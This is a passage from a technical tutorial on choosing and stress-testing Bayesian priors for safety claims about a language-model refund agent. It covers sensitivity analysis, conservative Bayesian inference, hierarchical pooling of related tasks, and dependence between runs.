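| 30 permitted, 1 forbidden | 0.0046 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |
| 3 permitted, 4 forbidden | 0.013 | 0.0077 | 0.0033 |

Dividing the permitted outputs into more categories hardly affects the bound under the uniform and Jeffreys priors, because the forbidden refund's parameter stays the same and the agent has taken hundreds of steps in each state. Under Perks's prior, the parameter drops from 1/4 to 1/31, and the bound falls below the claimed limit of 0.001. A shop that used Perks's prior could therefore pass the safety test by listing more kinds of harmless messages.

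*Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) calls a related problem with Jeffreys's prior the multinomial paradox. An analyst can always add categories in which nothing has happened, and each one lowers the estimates for the others. With enough empty categories, those estimates approach zero.

Several statisticians treat this dependence as a defect. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* proposes that conclusions should not depend on how the analyst divides up the possible outcomes, and notes that the standard default priors violate this principle. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) applies the principle to a claim about a single category, where the uncertainty should stay the same if the analyst pools or divides the other categories.

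For a safety claim, the assessor can comply simply by reducing each output row to two entries, forbidden and permitted, and setting the forbidden entry's parameter directly. This keeps all the information the claim needs. If the shop later wants a finer list, it can divide the two parameters among the new categories, and the forbidden and permitted totals will keep the same Beta distributions. Berger and colleagues' preferred prior for a single category of interest works this way, giving 1/2 to that category and 1/2 to all the others combined, however many there are.

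### What a neutral row implies about whole runs

A prior can look neutral for one step and still make an extreme prediction about a run. Take a controller with one state, four outputs and the uniform prior. The probability f of the forbidden refund then has a Beta(1, 3) distribution. The chance of 20 clean steps in a row, averaged over that distribution, is

3/(3 + 20) ≈ 0.13

so before any testing the assessor expects 87% of runs to be violations. The smaller parameters are only a little less pessimistic.

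| Prior | Expected share of runs with a violation | Prior probability that θ is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 87% | 0.015% |
| Jeffreys | 76% | 0.9% |
| Perks | 62% | 7.6% |

Under the uniform prior there is also a 50% chance that more than 99% of runs are violations. Nobody would test such an agent on 1,000 requests or propose it for use. The expected share of violations rises with the length of the run and reaches 99.7% at 1,000 steps.

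The same thing happens with other quantities that combine several probabilities. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014) describes an index from 0 to 1 that measures how evenly probability is spread over eight categories. A Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to 1 concentrates this index above 0.5. The paper describes this as a feature of the prior and not of the conclusions. With 10,000 observations, the posteriors from four different Dirichlet priors all peaked near 0.4.

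That reply is half right for the refund agent. If the assessor wants every value of θ from 0 to 1 to be equally likely, the one-state controller needs a Beta(1, 20) prior on f. This lowers the expected share of runs with a violation from 87% to 50%. But after 1,000 clean runs, the bound on θ is 0.0030 under both priors because the posteriors, Beta(1, 20003) and Beta(1, 20020), are nearly identical.

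In a state with only four clean steps, however, the two priors give posteriors of Beta(1, 7) and Beta(1, 24), so the 95% bounds on f are 35% and 12%.

In these comparisons, the two parameters of a Beta prior affect the bound differently. The first, for the forbidden output, has a large effect after any number of clean steps. The second, for all other outputs, has little effect once the number of steps in that state is much larger than the parameter. An assessor who raises the second parameter to correct the 87% will therefore have a more believable prior but almost the same bound in W and R.

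### After one violation

Suppose one of the 400 outputs in R had been a forbidden refund. The forbidden parameter in R would rise by 1, and θ would be approximately a gamma variable with shape M × a + 1, divided by 1,000.

| Forbidden refunds in the log | Uniform | Jeffreys | Perks | Uniform divided by Perks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0047 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | 2.5 |
| 1, in R | 0.0063 | 0.0047 | 0.0039 | 1.6 |
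| 10, in R | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 1.1 |

The violation doubles the bound under Perks's prior but raises it by only a third under the uniform prior, which already included the equivalent of one forbidden refund in each state. The two priors now give much closer bounds, although the agent is plainly worse than before. After ten violations, the choice of default prior hardly affects the bound.

A single violation in R would make its posterior under Haldane's prior proper, with a mean of 1 in 400, so the assessor could use that prior for R. The posterior for W would still be improper, because a forbidden refund in R provides no information about W when the rows are independent.

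Engineers usually repair a system after a serious failure and start a new record, so most safety claims rest on records with no failures. The choice among default priors changes the bound most for these records.

### When data overwhelm the prior

The refund agent's transition rows have enough data that the prior hardly matters. The posterior mean for moving from W to R is 1.724% with a prior parameter of 1 and 1.720% with a parameter of 1/4.

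For an event that has never happened, more data lower every bound but leave the ratios between them unchanged. After N clean runs the bounds are 4.7/N, 3.0/N and 1.9/N, so the uniform prior's bound is 2.5 times that of Perks's prior however large N is. The ratios approach 1 as the number of violations grows, and the prior has little effect once that number is much larger than the sum of the forbidden parameters over the states.

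Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reach a similar view for self-driving cars. An assessor who chooses a complete prior because it is mathematically convenient usually adds assumptions that no evidence supports. These assumptions may do no harm when the data outweigh the prior, but with few or no failures the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to them.

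A safety decision only requires the bounds from all the reasonable priors to fall on the same side of the limit, even if the bounds differ.

| Clean runs | Uniform | Jeffreys | Perks | Is the claim supported at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0047 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | Under none of the priors |
| 3,000 | 0.0016 | just under 0.0010 | 0.0006 | Depends on the prior |
| 5,000 | 0.00095 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | Under all three |

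Between about 1,900 and 4,700 clean runs, the choice of default prior decides whether the two-state agent passes. A developer that switched from the uniform prior to Jeffreys's could stop 1,700 runs earlier. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of shortening road tests for automated driving, and counts a method as a reduction only if it reaches the same confidence with less effort. A change of prior doesn't meet that standard unless someone can show that the new prior describes the agent better.

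The prior affects the estimate longest in states the agent rarely reaches. If the agent takes only four steps in a state per 1,000 runs, and the first four are clean, the posterior mean for the forbidden refund there is 12.5% under the uniform prior and 5% under Perks's. The agent would need 100,000 runs to take 400 steps in that state, as many as it has already taken in R. Until then, both parameters of the prior matter. Staged tests, like those for failed tool calls, would produce those steps sooner.

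No default prior solves this. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) calls it hopeless to look for a good automatic prior with three observations and about 1,000 parameters, and concludes that some outside guidance is unavoidable. An agent model with many states and outputs can easily have rows with that little data.

Another approach is to put a prior on the parameter itself and update that prior with the counts. Berger and colleagues develop this hierarchical method for large tables. It would help the shop very little, because in a symmetric prior the counts inform the parameter mainly through how evenly the agent divides its steps among messages, look-ups and permitted refunds. That division has no obvious connection with whether the agent breaks the refund rules.

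### How to carry out a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for a range of priors and reports how the conclusion changes. Salako and Muhammad describe the version in robust Bayesian statistics, where the analyst finds the highest and lowest result over a whole collection of priors. A small gap means that ignorance about the prior is tolerable. For an agent, the work can go like this:

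1. Before looking at the test results, settle the states, the outputs, the main prior and the alternatives. Someone who chooses the prior afterwards can choose the one that passes.
2. Vary the parameter for the forbidden output, for example from 0.1 to 1. Use a logarithmic scale, because small values affect the bound most.
3. Vary the parameter for the permitted outputs separately. Start with the states that have few steps, and vary the transition priors for those states too.
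4. Vary the number of states by merging some and splitting others. Do this once with a fixed parameter in each state and once with a fixed sum over the states.
5. For every prior, calculate the share of runs that it implies will be violations. Remove a prior from the main comparison if nobody who knows the agent could defend that figure, and record the reason.
6. Recalculate the 95% bound on θ and the probability that the claim is true. For priors with small parameters, use exact sampling to check the gamma approximation in any state with few steps.

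Two plots show most of what a reviewer needs. The first shows the 95% bound against the forbidden parameter, with a curve for each number of states and a horizontal line at the claimed limit. Winkler and colleagues plot the bound for their contrast agent against the prior parameter in the same way. The second shows the bound against the number of clean runs, with a curve for each prior, so a reviewer can see how many more runs would bring every curve below the limit.

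The text of a safety case should state the parameter value at which each curve crosses the limit. For the refund agent with two states and 1,000 clean runs, the bound falls below 0.001 only if the forbidden parameter is less than about 0.096. Anyone who claims that the agent is safe enough on this record has to defend a prior at least that optimistic. A reviewer can discuss that one figure without judging a whole family of distributions. Which priors people who know the agent can defend, and how to work with a set of them, depends on evidence outside the log.

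A conclusion depends on the prior if one defensible prior puts the bound below the limit and another puts it above. The assessor should then report both bounds and treat the claim as unsupported until further runs resolve the disagreement or other evidence justifies excluding one of the priors. If all the bounds are on the same side of the limit, the conclusion is the same under all of these priors, even when the bounds differ by a factor of two or three. At 1,000 clean runs, for instance, the shop can't support its claim under the uniform, Jeffreys or Perks prior, so there is no need to settle which of them to use.

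The check has to cover the number of states as well as the parameters. At 5,000 clean runs, the agent passes under all three priors when it is modelled with two states. With ten states and the same parameter for each, it fails under all three, with bounds of 0.0031, 0.0018 and 0.0011. If the sum of the forbidden parameters is held at 1, the bound is 0.0006 with either number of states. The shop would have to decide whether its engineers split the agent's behaviour because they suspected ten separate hazards or only because ten states described the log better.

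## Choosing a prior that a reviewer can accept

The shop can't tell from the log which default prior to use, but it might be able to tell from other evidence. The shop may have run an earlier version of the agent, the agent may handle several similar tasks, and the engineers know how the payment system works. Any of these can justify a prior, provided a reviewer can follow the steps from the evidence to the numbers.

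### Runs of an earlier version

Suppose the previous version of the refund agent completed 4,000 runs without a violation, with the same mix of ordinary work and recovery. Hariri and colleagues allow an evaluator to put earlier results into a Dirichlet prior when there is good reason to reuse them. But the updated agent may behave differently, so the shop counts each old run as a fraction w of a new one. It multiplies every count in the old log by w and adds the results to the prior parameters.

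With a uniform starting prior, the 95% bound on θ after 1,000 new clean runs is about 4.744/(1,000 + 4,000w). It falls from 0.0047 at w = 0 to 0.0016 at w = 0.5. To get below the claimed limit of 0.001, the shop would need a w of at least 0.94, which treats the two versions as almost the same agent.

No formula gives w, so its exact value is a judgement, though a reworded greeting justifies a higher value than a new language model does. A clean old record also doesn't settle which default prior to use, because the bound under the uniform prior is still 2.5 times the bound under Perks's prior.

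If the old version did commit violations, the shop should carry them over with the same weight as the clean runs, even if engineers have fixed the cause and want to drop them. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997, in a result cited by Salako and Muhammad, that keeping the whole record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious. In one of their examples, software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly, where a demand is one request to the software. Under a uniform prior, showing this takes 4,602 test demands if none fails and 9,229 in total if one does. A tester who started again after a very early failure would therefore stop after about half as many demands as one who counted that failure.

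A series of improving versions is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Zhao and colleagues, who studied self-driving cars, point out that human drivers may take over less and less often even though some updates make the car worse. A forecast based on the trend would miss a bad update until failures began to appear. They would accept such a forecast as the source of a prior only if its high-confidence predictions had been right as often as that confidence implied.

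### Pooling related tasks

Suppose only 50 of the shop's 1,000 test runs concern gift cards, and all 50 are clean. With a separate uniform prior for gift cards, the mean violation probability is 1.9% and the 95% upper bound is 5.7%. Pooling would also use the other 950 runs.

A hierarchical model does this by giving each type of task its own violation probability, drawn from a shared distribution, Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν). μ is the average across types, and ν sets how closely the types cluster around it. Both are unknown, so each has its own prior. The estimate for each type combines its own data with the average, giving more weight to the average when ν is larger. This is called partial pooling. For known μ and ν, a type with n clean runs has a posterior mean of μν/(ν + n). With μ = 0.001 and ν = 1,000, the mean for gift cards falls to 0.095%, a twentieth of the figure without pooling.

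HiBayES, a framework for evaluating language models, works this way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) build on it in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They pool results for closely related tasks, such as coding in Python and in C++, but keep coding and law separate because an assessor can learn little about one from failures in the other.

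Pooling is reasonable if, before seeing the data, nobody has a reason to expect one type of task to be worse than the rest. If the shop's engineers suspect that gift cards attract fraud, 950 clean runs on other orders shouldn't lower the estimate for gift cards. When no type has any violations, the data provide almost no information about how much the types differ, so the prior on ν largely determines how strongly the model pools them.

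### Expert judgement and double counting

After reviewing the payment system, the engineers say they are 90% sure the agent violates the rules in at most 1 run in 10,000. An ordinary Bayesian update needs a complete distribution, so the assessor looks for one that matches their judgment. Beta(1, 23025) does, because it puts 90% of its probability below 0.0001. But it also implies that the chance of the rate exceeding 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 10 billion. The engineers never made that claim, and with this prior the agent would pass without any test runs.

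If the engineers watched the 1,000 test runs before they gave their opinion, their 90% already reflects those runs, and an assessor who updates it with the same log counts the evidence twice. With a uniform prior on θ, for example, counting 1,000 clean runs once gives a 63% probability that the claim is true, and counting them twice gives 86%.

Some double counting is harder to spot. The old version's record may enter the prior with reduced weight, then enter again through the engineers' confidence, which is based mainly on that record. In a pooled model, an analyst may estimate μ from all the runs, treat it as known, and then update the probability for each type of task with that type's runs, which counts those runs twice. A full hierarchical model avoids this by estimating μ and the separate probabilities together.

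The best protection against counting evidence twice is to write down the prior before testing, with a dated list of the evidence it is based on. A reviewer can then check that each item enters the calculation only once.

### The worst prior that fits one stated belief

Conservative Bayesian inference uses the engineers' statement without turning it into a full distribution. Many priors are consistent with the statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) prove which prior this is, for records with and without failures, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

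For a clean record, the argument is short. Let t be the prior confidence that θ is at most e, and let p be the limit in the claim, with p larger than e. The assessor has seen n clean runs, which have probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. To make the claim look as doubtful as possible, a prior has to distribute its probability like this:

1. It must put a probability of t between 0 and e. Clean runs favour low values of θ, so the claim gets the least support if all of this probability is at e itself.
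2. It should put nothing between e and p, because any probability there would also support the claim.
3. The remaining 1 − t must therefore be above p. Clean runs count more strongly against higher values, so this probability survives the test best if it is only just above p.

The worst prior therefore allows only two values, e and a value barely above p. By Bayes' rule, the posterior confidence that θ is at most p is

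t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the refund agent, t = 0.9, e = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and n = 1,000. The formula gives 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or 0.957, so the shop can support its claim at the 95% level. A uniform prior on θ gives only 0.633 for the same runs.

No engineer believes that θ has only two possible values. Salako and Muhammad explain that the assessor believes only the stated constraint, and that the two-point prior is the least favourable prior that satisfies it.

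This calculation uses whole runs, so it doesn't need the states W and R or the Markov assumption. However, it can't be used to predict what will happen if the payment service deteriorates and the agent spends more time in recovery. It also assumes that runs are independent, which other conservative results relax.

### What carries the weight

The method gives a higher figure than a uniform prior, which seems surprising because it is designed for caution. This happens because of the odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

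| Prior | Odds before testing | Factor from 1,000 clean runs | Odds after testing | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on θ | 1 to 999 | 1,721 | 1.7 to 1 | 63.3% |
| Worst case with t = 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.46 | 22 to 1 | 95.7% |

Under the uniform prior, the claim is almost certainly false before testing. Most of the probability is on high violation rates, which 1,000 clean runs easily rule out, so the test has a very large effect. In the conservative calculation, the only alternative to a safe agent is one barely over the limit. Such an agent would complete 1,000 clean runs 37% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent at e. The test therefore multiplies the odds by only about two and a half, and nearly all the confidence comes from the engineers' initial 90%.

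The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the engineers did not specify, but it takes their statements as given, so the result depends heavily on t.

| Prior confidence t that θ is at most 0.0001 | Confidence in the claim after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 91% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 96% | 830 |
| 95% | 98% | 0 |

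An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test runs. The value of e matters much less. With t at 90%, the final confidence is 96.1% if e is zero, 95.7% if e is 0.0001, and 93.7% if e is 0.0005.

However, Zhao and colleagues note that no amount of testing supports a limit below e, because a prior that fits the stated belief could put all its probability above that limit. Limits just above e require more testing than they would under the uniform prior. To claim that θ is below 0.00012, the shop would need about 37,000 clean runs instead of 25,000.

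### Evidence for the stated belief

The engineers' 90% also needs support. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that proved as safe as intended after long use, and then lowering that figure to allow for doubts about the data.

Suppose the shop knows of 40 comparable agents, 36 of which met the target of 1 violation in 10,000 runs. That is 90%, but with so few agents the true share could easily be lower. A uniform prior on the share gives a lower 95% credible bound of 79%. With t = 0.79, the final confidence in the claim drops from 95.7% to 90%, so the shop no longer reaches 95%. Collecting this history also takes many runs. An assessor who starts from a uniform prior on the violation rate needs about 30,000 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a single agent meets such a target.

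Engineers can more easily justify high confidence in a simple component that they can check with conventional methods. In the car example, the 90% might be based on a backup system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop without using machine learning. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a check in the payment system that blocks improper refunds. A reviewer would learn much more from evidence that this check works than from a general impression that the language model behaves well.

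Such a check might even justify some belief that a violation is impossible. In their paper on robots in extreme environments, Zhao and colleagues take a prior probability t that a catastrophic failure can't happen and show that, after n clean trials, the posterior mean failure probability is at most

(1 − t)/(t(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

If the prior gives a probability of t = 0.9 that the check never fails, then after 1,000 clean runs the expected probability of failure per run is at most about 0.00004. A uniform prior gives a mean of 0.001, about 24 times higher. But a single violation would show that the check can fail, which would rule out the belief that made the limit so low. In a simulated example, an underwater vehicle turned valves, and the true probability of catastrophic failure from its unsafe state was 0.00001 per step. After 49 missions the estimate was 0.000032, which is cautious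 because it is higher than the true value.

### The self-driving car results

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the question of how many miles self-driving cars must cover without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The question came from a widely cited study by RAND, a research organisation. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Without using a prior, RAND calculated that 95% confidence would require 275 million miles.

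If the manufacturer has 90% prior confidence that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, the conservative method requires 69 million miles of driving, compared with 476 million at 10% prior confidence. The 90% assumption, which comes from evidence about the design, reduces the required driving by about 200 million miles relative to RAND's figure.

The advantage disappears once there are deaths in the record.

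| Deaths in the record | Claimed limit, deaths per billion miles | Miles needed, uniform prior | Miles needed, worst case with t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 4.12 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 8.72 | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

After a death, the value of θ at or below e that gives the claim least support changes from e to the lowest rate the prior allows, because a nearly perfect car would hardly ever cause a death. The assessor therefore also has to state a lower limit on the rate. Zhao and colleagues use one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is. The result depends heavily on this limit. If it were one in 10¹² instead, the mileage required after one death would fall from 3.88 billion to about 2.2 billion.

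The result for the refund agent would be just as sensitive. If one of its 1,000 runs were a violation and the engineers had set a lower limit of 1 in 100,000, confidence in the claim would fall from 95.7% to 19%. With no lower limit, it would fall to zero. With the same violation, the uniform prior would give 26%.

Zhao and colleagues also consider evidence from an earlier version. In place of a weight w, they use the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim made for it. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, the new version must drive another 19 million miles, and with 80% confidence, another 170 million.

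The same formula applies to the shop. After 1,000 clean runs of an old version with t = 0.9, the new version needs about 110 clean runs if the engineers are 99% sure that it is no worse, and about 2,180 if they are 80% sure. A new agent needs only 830 runs if the engineers are directly 90% sure about it. At 80%, the old record helps less than this direct belief because the worst prior leaves a 20% chance that the update made the agent worse.

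More runs of the old version can raise the requirement. With 10,000 old runs instead of 1,000, the new version needs about 2,990 clean runs at 80% confidence. The longer record makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect, and the worst prior pairs an almost perfect old version with a new version just over the limit.

### The price of caution when beliefs are weak

Salako and Muhammad extend the method by letting the assessor state prior probabilities for any number of intervals and by calculating the lowest probability that the next m demands will all succeed. In their main comparison, they start from the uniform prior and keep only the probabilities it gives to three intervals. In one version, the intervals are failure rates up to 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The table gives the total number of demands needed for a 99%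 chance that the next 46 will all succeed.

| Failures in the record | Complete uniform prior | Worst prior with the same three probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

For records with no failures, the worst case required between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands across the three claims and three values of the upper boundary they tried.

The cautious approach requires ten times as much testing here, but only a quarter of RAND's miles in the car example, because the stated beliefs differ. The manufacturer was 90% sure of a very low rate, whereas the uniform prior assigns a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor states probabilities for more and narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the answer from the complete prior, so a well-supported extra belief can greatly reduce the testing needed.

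With only two intervals, one failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many demands have succeeded. This is because the prior can put all its probability on software that never fails and software that nearly always fails, and the failure rules out the first kind. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this result is too pessimistic. In their view, it is correct because the assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude software that nearly always fails.

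The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose the shop has only 100 clean runs and wants to know the highest expected violation rate consistent with t = 0.9. The two-point prior from the earlier derivation, with values at 0.0001 and just above 0.001, gives 0.00018. Moving the higher value to about 0.01 gives 0.00049. An assessor who reused the earlier prior would therefore report as conservative a figure that is too low by a factor of almost three.

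### Sets of Dirichlet priors

The methods above work with the violation probability of a whole run or demand. An assessor who wants to keep the controller's rows can instead use a set of Dirichlet priors for each row. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* proposes such a set, the imprecise Dirichlet model, and argues that conclusions shouldn't depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes.

The model fixes the prior weight s but lets the prior mean of each output be anything between 0 and 1. If an output has occurred nᵢ times in n steps and its prior mean is m, its posterior mean is (sm + nᵢ)/(s + n). As m goes from 0 to 1, the posterior mean goes from nᵢ/(s + n) to (s + nᵢ)/(s + n). For an output that has never occurred, the posterior mean lies between 0 and s/(s + n).

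With s = 1, the mean probability of a forbidden refund in R lies between 0 and 1/401 (about 0.25%). With s = 2, the upper bound is about 0.50%. Splitting the permitted outputs into 30 kinds doesn't change either figure, because s is a total for the whole row.

The shop still has to choose s, and it needs bounds as well as means. At the unfavourable end of the range, the forbidden refund has a parameter of s in each state. With s = 1 this matches the uniform prior, so the 95% bound on θ is again 0.0047. With s = 2 the bound is 0.0078, and the shop would need about 7,750 clean runs to support its claim. At the favourable end the bound is zero. Splitting a state still raises the upper figure, because each state adds its own s.

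Zhao and colleagues use narrower sets of priors for the ordinary moves of their underwater vehicle, with one range for the prior mean and another for the prior weight. For one rare move, experts put the probability between 0.001 and 0.01, with a weight of 100 to 300 observations. Data from the 49 simulated missions narrowed this to between 0.0014 and 0.0032. This is a range of posterior means, not a credible interval, and the true value of 0.001 was just below it.

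### The hierarchical study of language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine pooling with sets of priors in a method called HIP-LLM. The method puts a Beta(a, b) prior on the average success rate μ and a Gamma(c, d) prior on the clustering parameter ν. Because a, b, c and d each vary within a range, the method produces a band of posterior distributions.

They show how to turn an expert's vague opinion into such ranges. In their example, the expert thinks that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with about as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would give. They translate this into ranges of 8 to 18 for a, 2 to 4 for b, and 3 to 10 for c, with d fixed at 0.1. The prior mean of ν is c/d, which runs from 30 to 100 as intended. But the prior mean of μ is a/(a + b), which is only 67% when a = 8 and b = 4. Separate ranges for a and b allow combinations that the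 expert ruled out, so an assessor should check the most extreme combinations before using the ranges.

The comparison of methods used a simulated model with a known overall success rate of 0.586, tested on 1,900 tasks of four kinds. The results below are for the case where each method was given the true mix of tasks.

| Method | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform priors | 0.578 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
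| Separate priors centred on the true rates | 0.580 | 0.554 to 0.604 |
| HiBayES | 0.575 | 0.546 to 0.601 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

The choice of prior moved HIP-LLM's median by only 0.008, while each 90% interval was at least 0.05 wide. The simulated model failed about 800 times, so the data outweighed the priors. For the refund agent, which has no recorded violations, the imprecise Dirichlet model gave bounds of zero and 0.0047. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the choice of prior matters little for rare events.

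The informative priors gave the smallest error of the three methods that produce a single estimate, but the researchers acknowledge that this is only because they had centred the priors on the right answers. Their results for samples ten times as large contain a mistake, since in two cases HIP-LLM's range of medians falls outside its 90% interval.

In tests of real models, the mix of tasks had a large effect on the average success rate. GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about short passages but only 55% of high-school reading questions, so its average falls from about 87% to 59% as the share of high-school questions rises from 10% to 90%. A well-supported prior is therefore of little use if it describes a different mix of tasks from the one the agent will meet.

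HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. The shop could therefore use the method only for whole runs that leave nothing behind for the next run.

### Whose beliefs the prior expresses

A prior is somebody's belief, and a safety case should name that person or group. In theoretical models of AI agents, researchers often interpret the prior as the agent's own initial uncertainty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a prior the designer builds into an agent is part of the agent, and therefore part of what the evaluation is supposed to judge. They instead measure the agent against the beliefs of its designer or of a third party.

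The same reasoning applies to a language model that, when asked, estimates its own chance of breaking the refund rules at 1 in a million. This estimate is an output of the system under test, so the shop can't simply adopt it as t. The shop could use it as evidence if earlier estimates of this kind had proved accurate.

Marklund and colleagues also distinguish between a designer's uncertainty about the world and uncertainty that remains because the designer has not yet worked out exactly what they want. The shop's prior on θ covers only uncertainty about how often the agent makes a forbidden refund. Any doubt about whether the engineers' definition of a forbidden refund matches the shop's policy belongs under another sub-claim of the safety case.

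Choosing between the designer's prior and a third party's is harder. The shop's engineers know more about the agent than an outside reviewer does, but they also have more to gain if it passes. With the conservative formula, the assessment can continue even if they disagree, because the shop can report the lowest value of t that supports its claim. For 1,000 clean runs and e = 0.0001, that value is 88.5%. The engineers, whose t is 90%, would accept the claim. A reviewer whose t was 80% would have only 91% confidence in the claim and would reject it, but another 730 clean runs would satisfy both.

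## When the recorded runs do not support the model

Another 730 clean runs would satisfy the sceptical reviewer only if each run is separate evidence about the agent in use. Every prior so far spreads probability over the parameters of a model, such as the rows of a controller or the violation rate of independent runs. If the model leaves out a state that matters, the runs influence one another, or conditions in use differ from those in the runs, more data will make the posterior narrower without bringing it closer to the truth.

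### States missing from the model

Suppose the refund agent never makes a forbidden refund after a single failed call but sometimes does after two or more in a row. The state R covers both situations. In the test, the average run had 0.40 recovery steps, of which 0.08 followed repeated failures. If the payment service then deteriorates so that the agent stays in R on 60% of moves instead of 21%, the average run has 0.73 recovery steps. The two-state model predicts that the risk from recovery will rise by about 80%. But the steps after repeated failures rise to 0.41 per run, so the true risk is about five times as high as in the test. No prior on R's outputs can prevent this error, because the model uses a single probability of a forbidden refund in R, while the agent's actual probability depends on how many calls have failed in a row.

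An engineer who suspects repeated failures can add a state for them, since the log records every failed call. Other conditions do not appear in the log. For example, a language model may lose track of a customer's order in a long conversation and so handle the next few requests badly. With a hidden Markov model, the engineer can infer such states from the outcomes.

The version in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* covers a language model that does many tasks in one continuous conversation. A hidden state changes from task to task, and each combination of state and task type has its own probability of success. The transition rows have Dirichlet priors. The success probabilities have Beta priors with a shared average, as in the partial pooling of HIP-LLM. Because the states are hidden, the paper approximates the posterior by Gibbs sampling, the same procedure that fills gaps in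 a log. Each round draws a complete sequence of states, draws new success probabilities from their Beta posteriors, and adjusts the shared average and the strength of pooling. The sampler ran for 12,000 rounds. The paper discards the first 2,000, which still depend on the starting values, and keeps every second round after that.

The paper compares this model with HIP-LLM, which treats tasks as independent, on simulated data with a known success rate. In one simulation, the hidden state stayed the same from one task to the next 90% of the time, and in the other, the tasks were independent. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to later outcomes, so a higher score is better.

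| Simulated tasks | Model | Error in the estimate | Width of the interval | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Hidden Markov | 0.0006 | 0.162 | −716.7 |
| Dependent | Independent tasks | 0.0075 | 0.024 | −737.7 |
| Independent | Hidden Markov | 0.0217 | 0.146 | −718.2 |
| Independent | Independent tasks | 0.0080 | 0.026 | −717.9 |

The hidden Markov model predicted later tasks far better than the simpler model on dependent data, and its estimate was closer to the truth. The simpler model had the smaller error and a slightly better log score when the data were independent, because the hidden Markov model's extra states added uncertainty without explaining anything in the data.

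The paper's conclusion that assuming independence can produce overconfident estimates is plausible, but the interval widths are weak evidence for it. The hidden Markov model's interval was almost as wide on independent data (0.146) as on dependent data (0.162), so most of the width comes from the model's flexibility. The narrow interval also did not clearly fail on the dependent data, since the error of 0.0075 is less than half its width. The 21-point gap in log score is much better evidence of dependence.

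The researchers then applied both models to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which answered reading questions and wrote code in long sessions. They fitted models with one to four hidden states to the first 70% of each session and scored them on the rest. For Claude's reading questions they chose three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state tended to persist, the best for about 45 tasks at a time. Yet using three states instead of one improved the log score by only 0.21, meaning the larger model gave the later outcomes a probability about 24% higher. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, which should destroy any dependence between neighbours, the interval became slightly wider (0.228 instead of 0.218). The real sessions therefore offer little evidence of dependence. They also came from benchmark questions in an artificial order, so they can't show how much a model's mistakes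 affect its later work with a real customer.

A further obstacle for the refund agent is that a hidden Markov model estimates which states are dangerous from the failures that occur in them, and the shop's log contains no forbidden refunds. The shop could fit the model to something more common, such as whether the agent looked up the right order, but it would then have to argue that the agent breaks the refund rules in the same states where it makes ordinary mistakes. The memory test in TraceToChain has the same limitation.

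Hidden states matter less when the claim is about whole runs under the tested conditions. With a uniform prior on θ, 1,000 independent clean runs give a 95% bound of about 0.003, whatever happens inside each run. A missing state matters most when the assessor uses the rows to predict something the test did not include, such as a run of 1,000 steps or a month of outages.

### Runs that resemble one another

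That bound of 0.003 still requires the runs to be independent. If a violation in one run makes a violation in the next more likely, (1 − θ)ⁿ is the wrong likelihood for a clean record.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the overall failure rate is θ, the probability of n successes in a row is

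(1 − θ) × (1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ))^(n−1)

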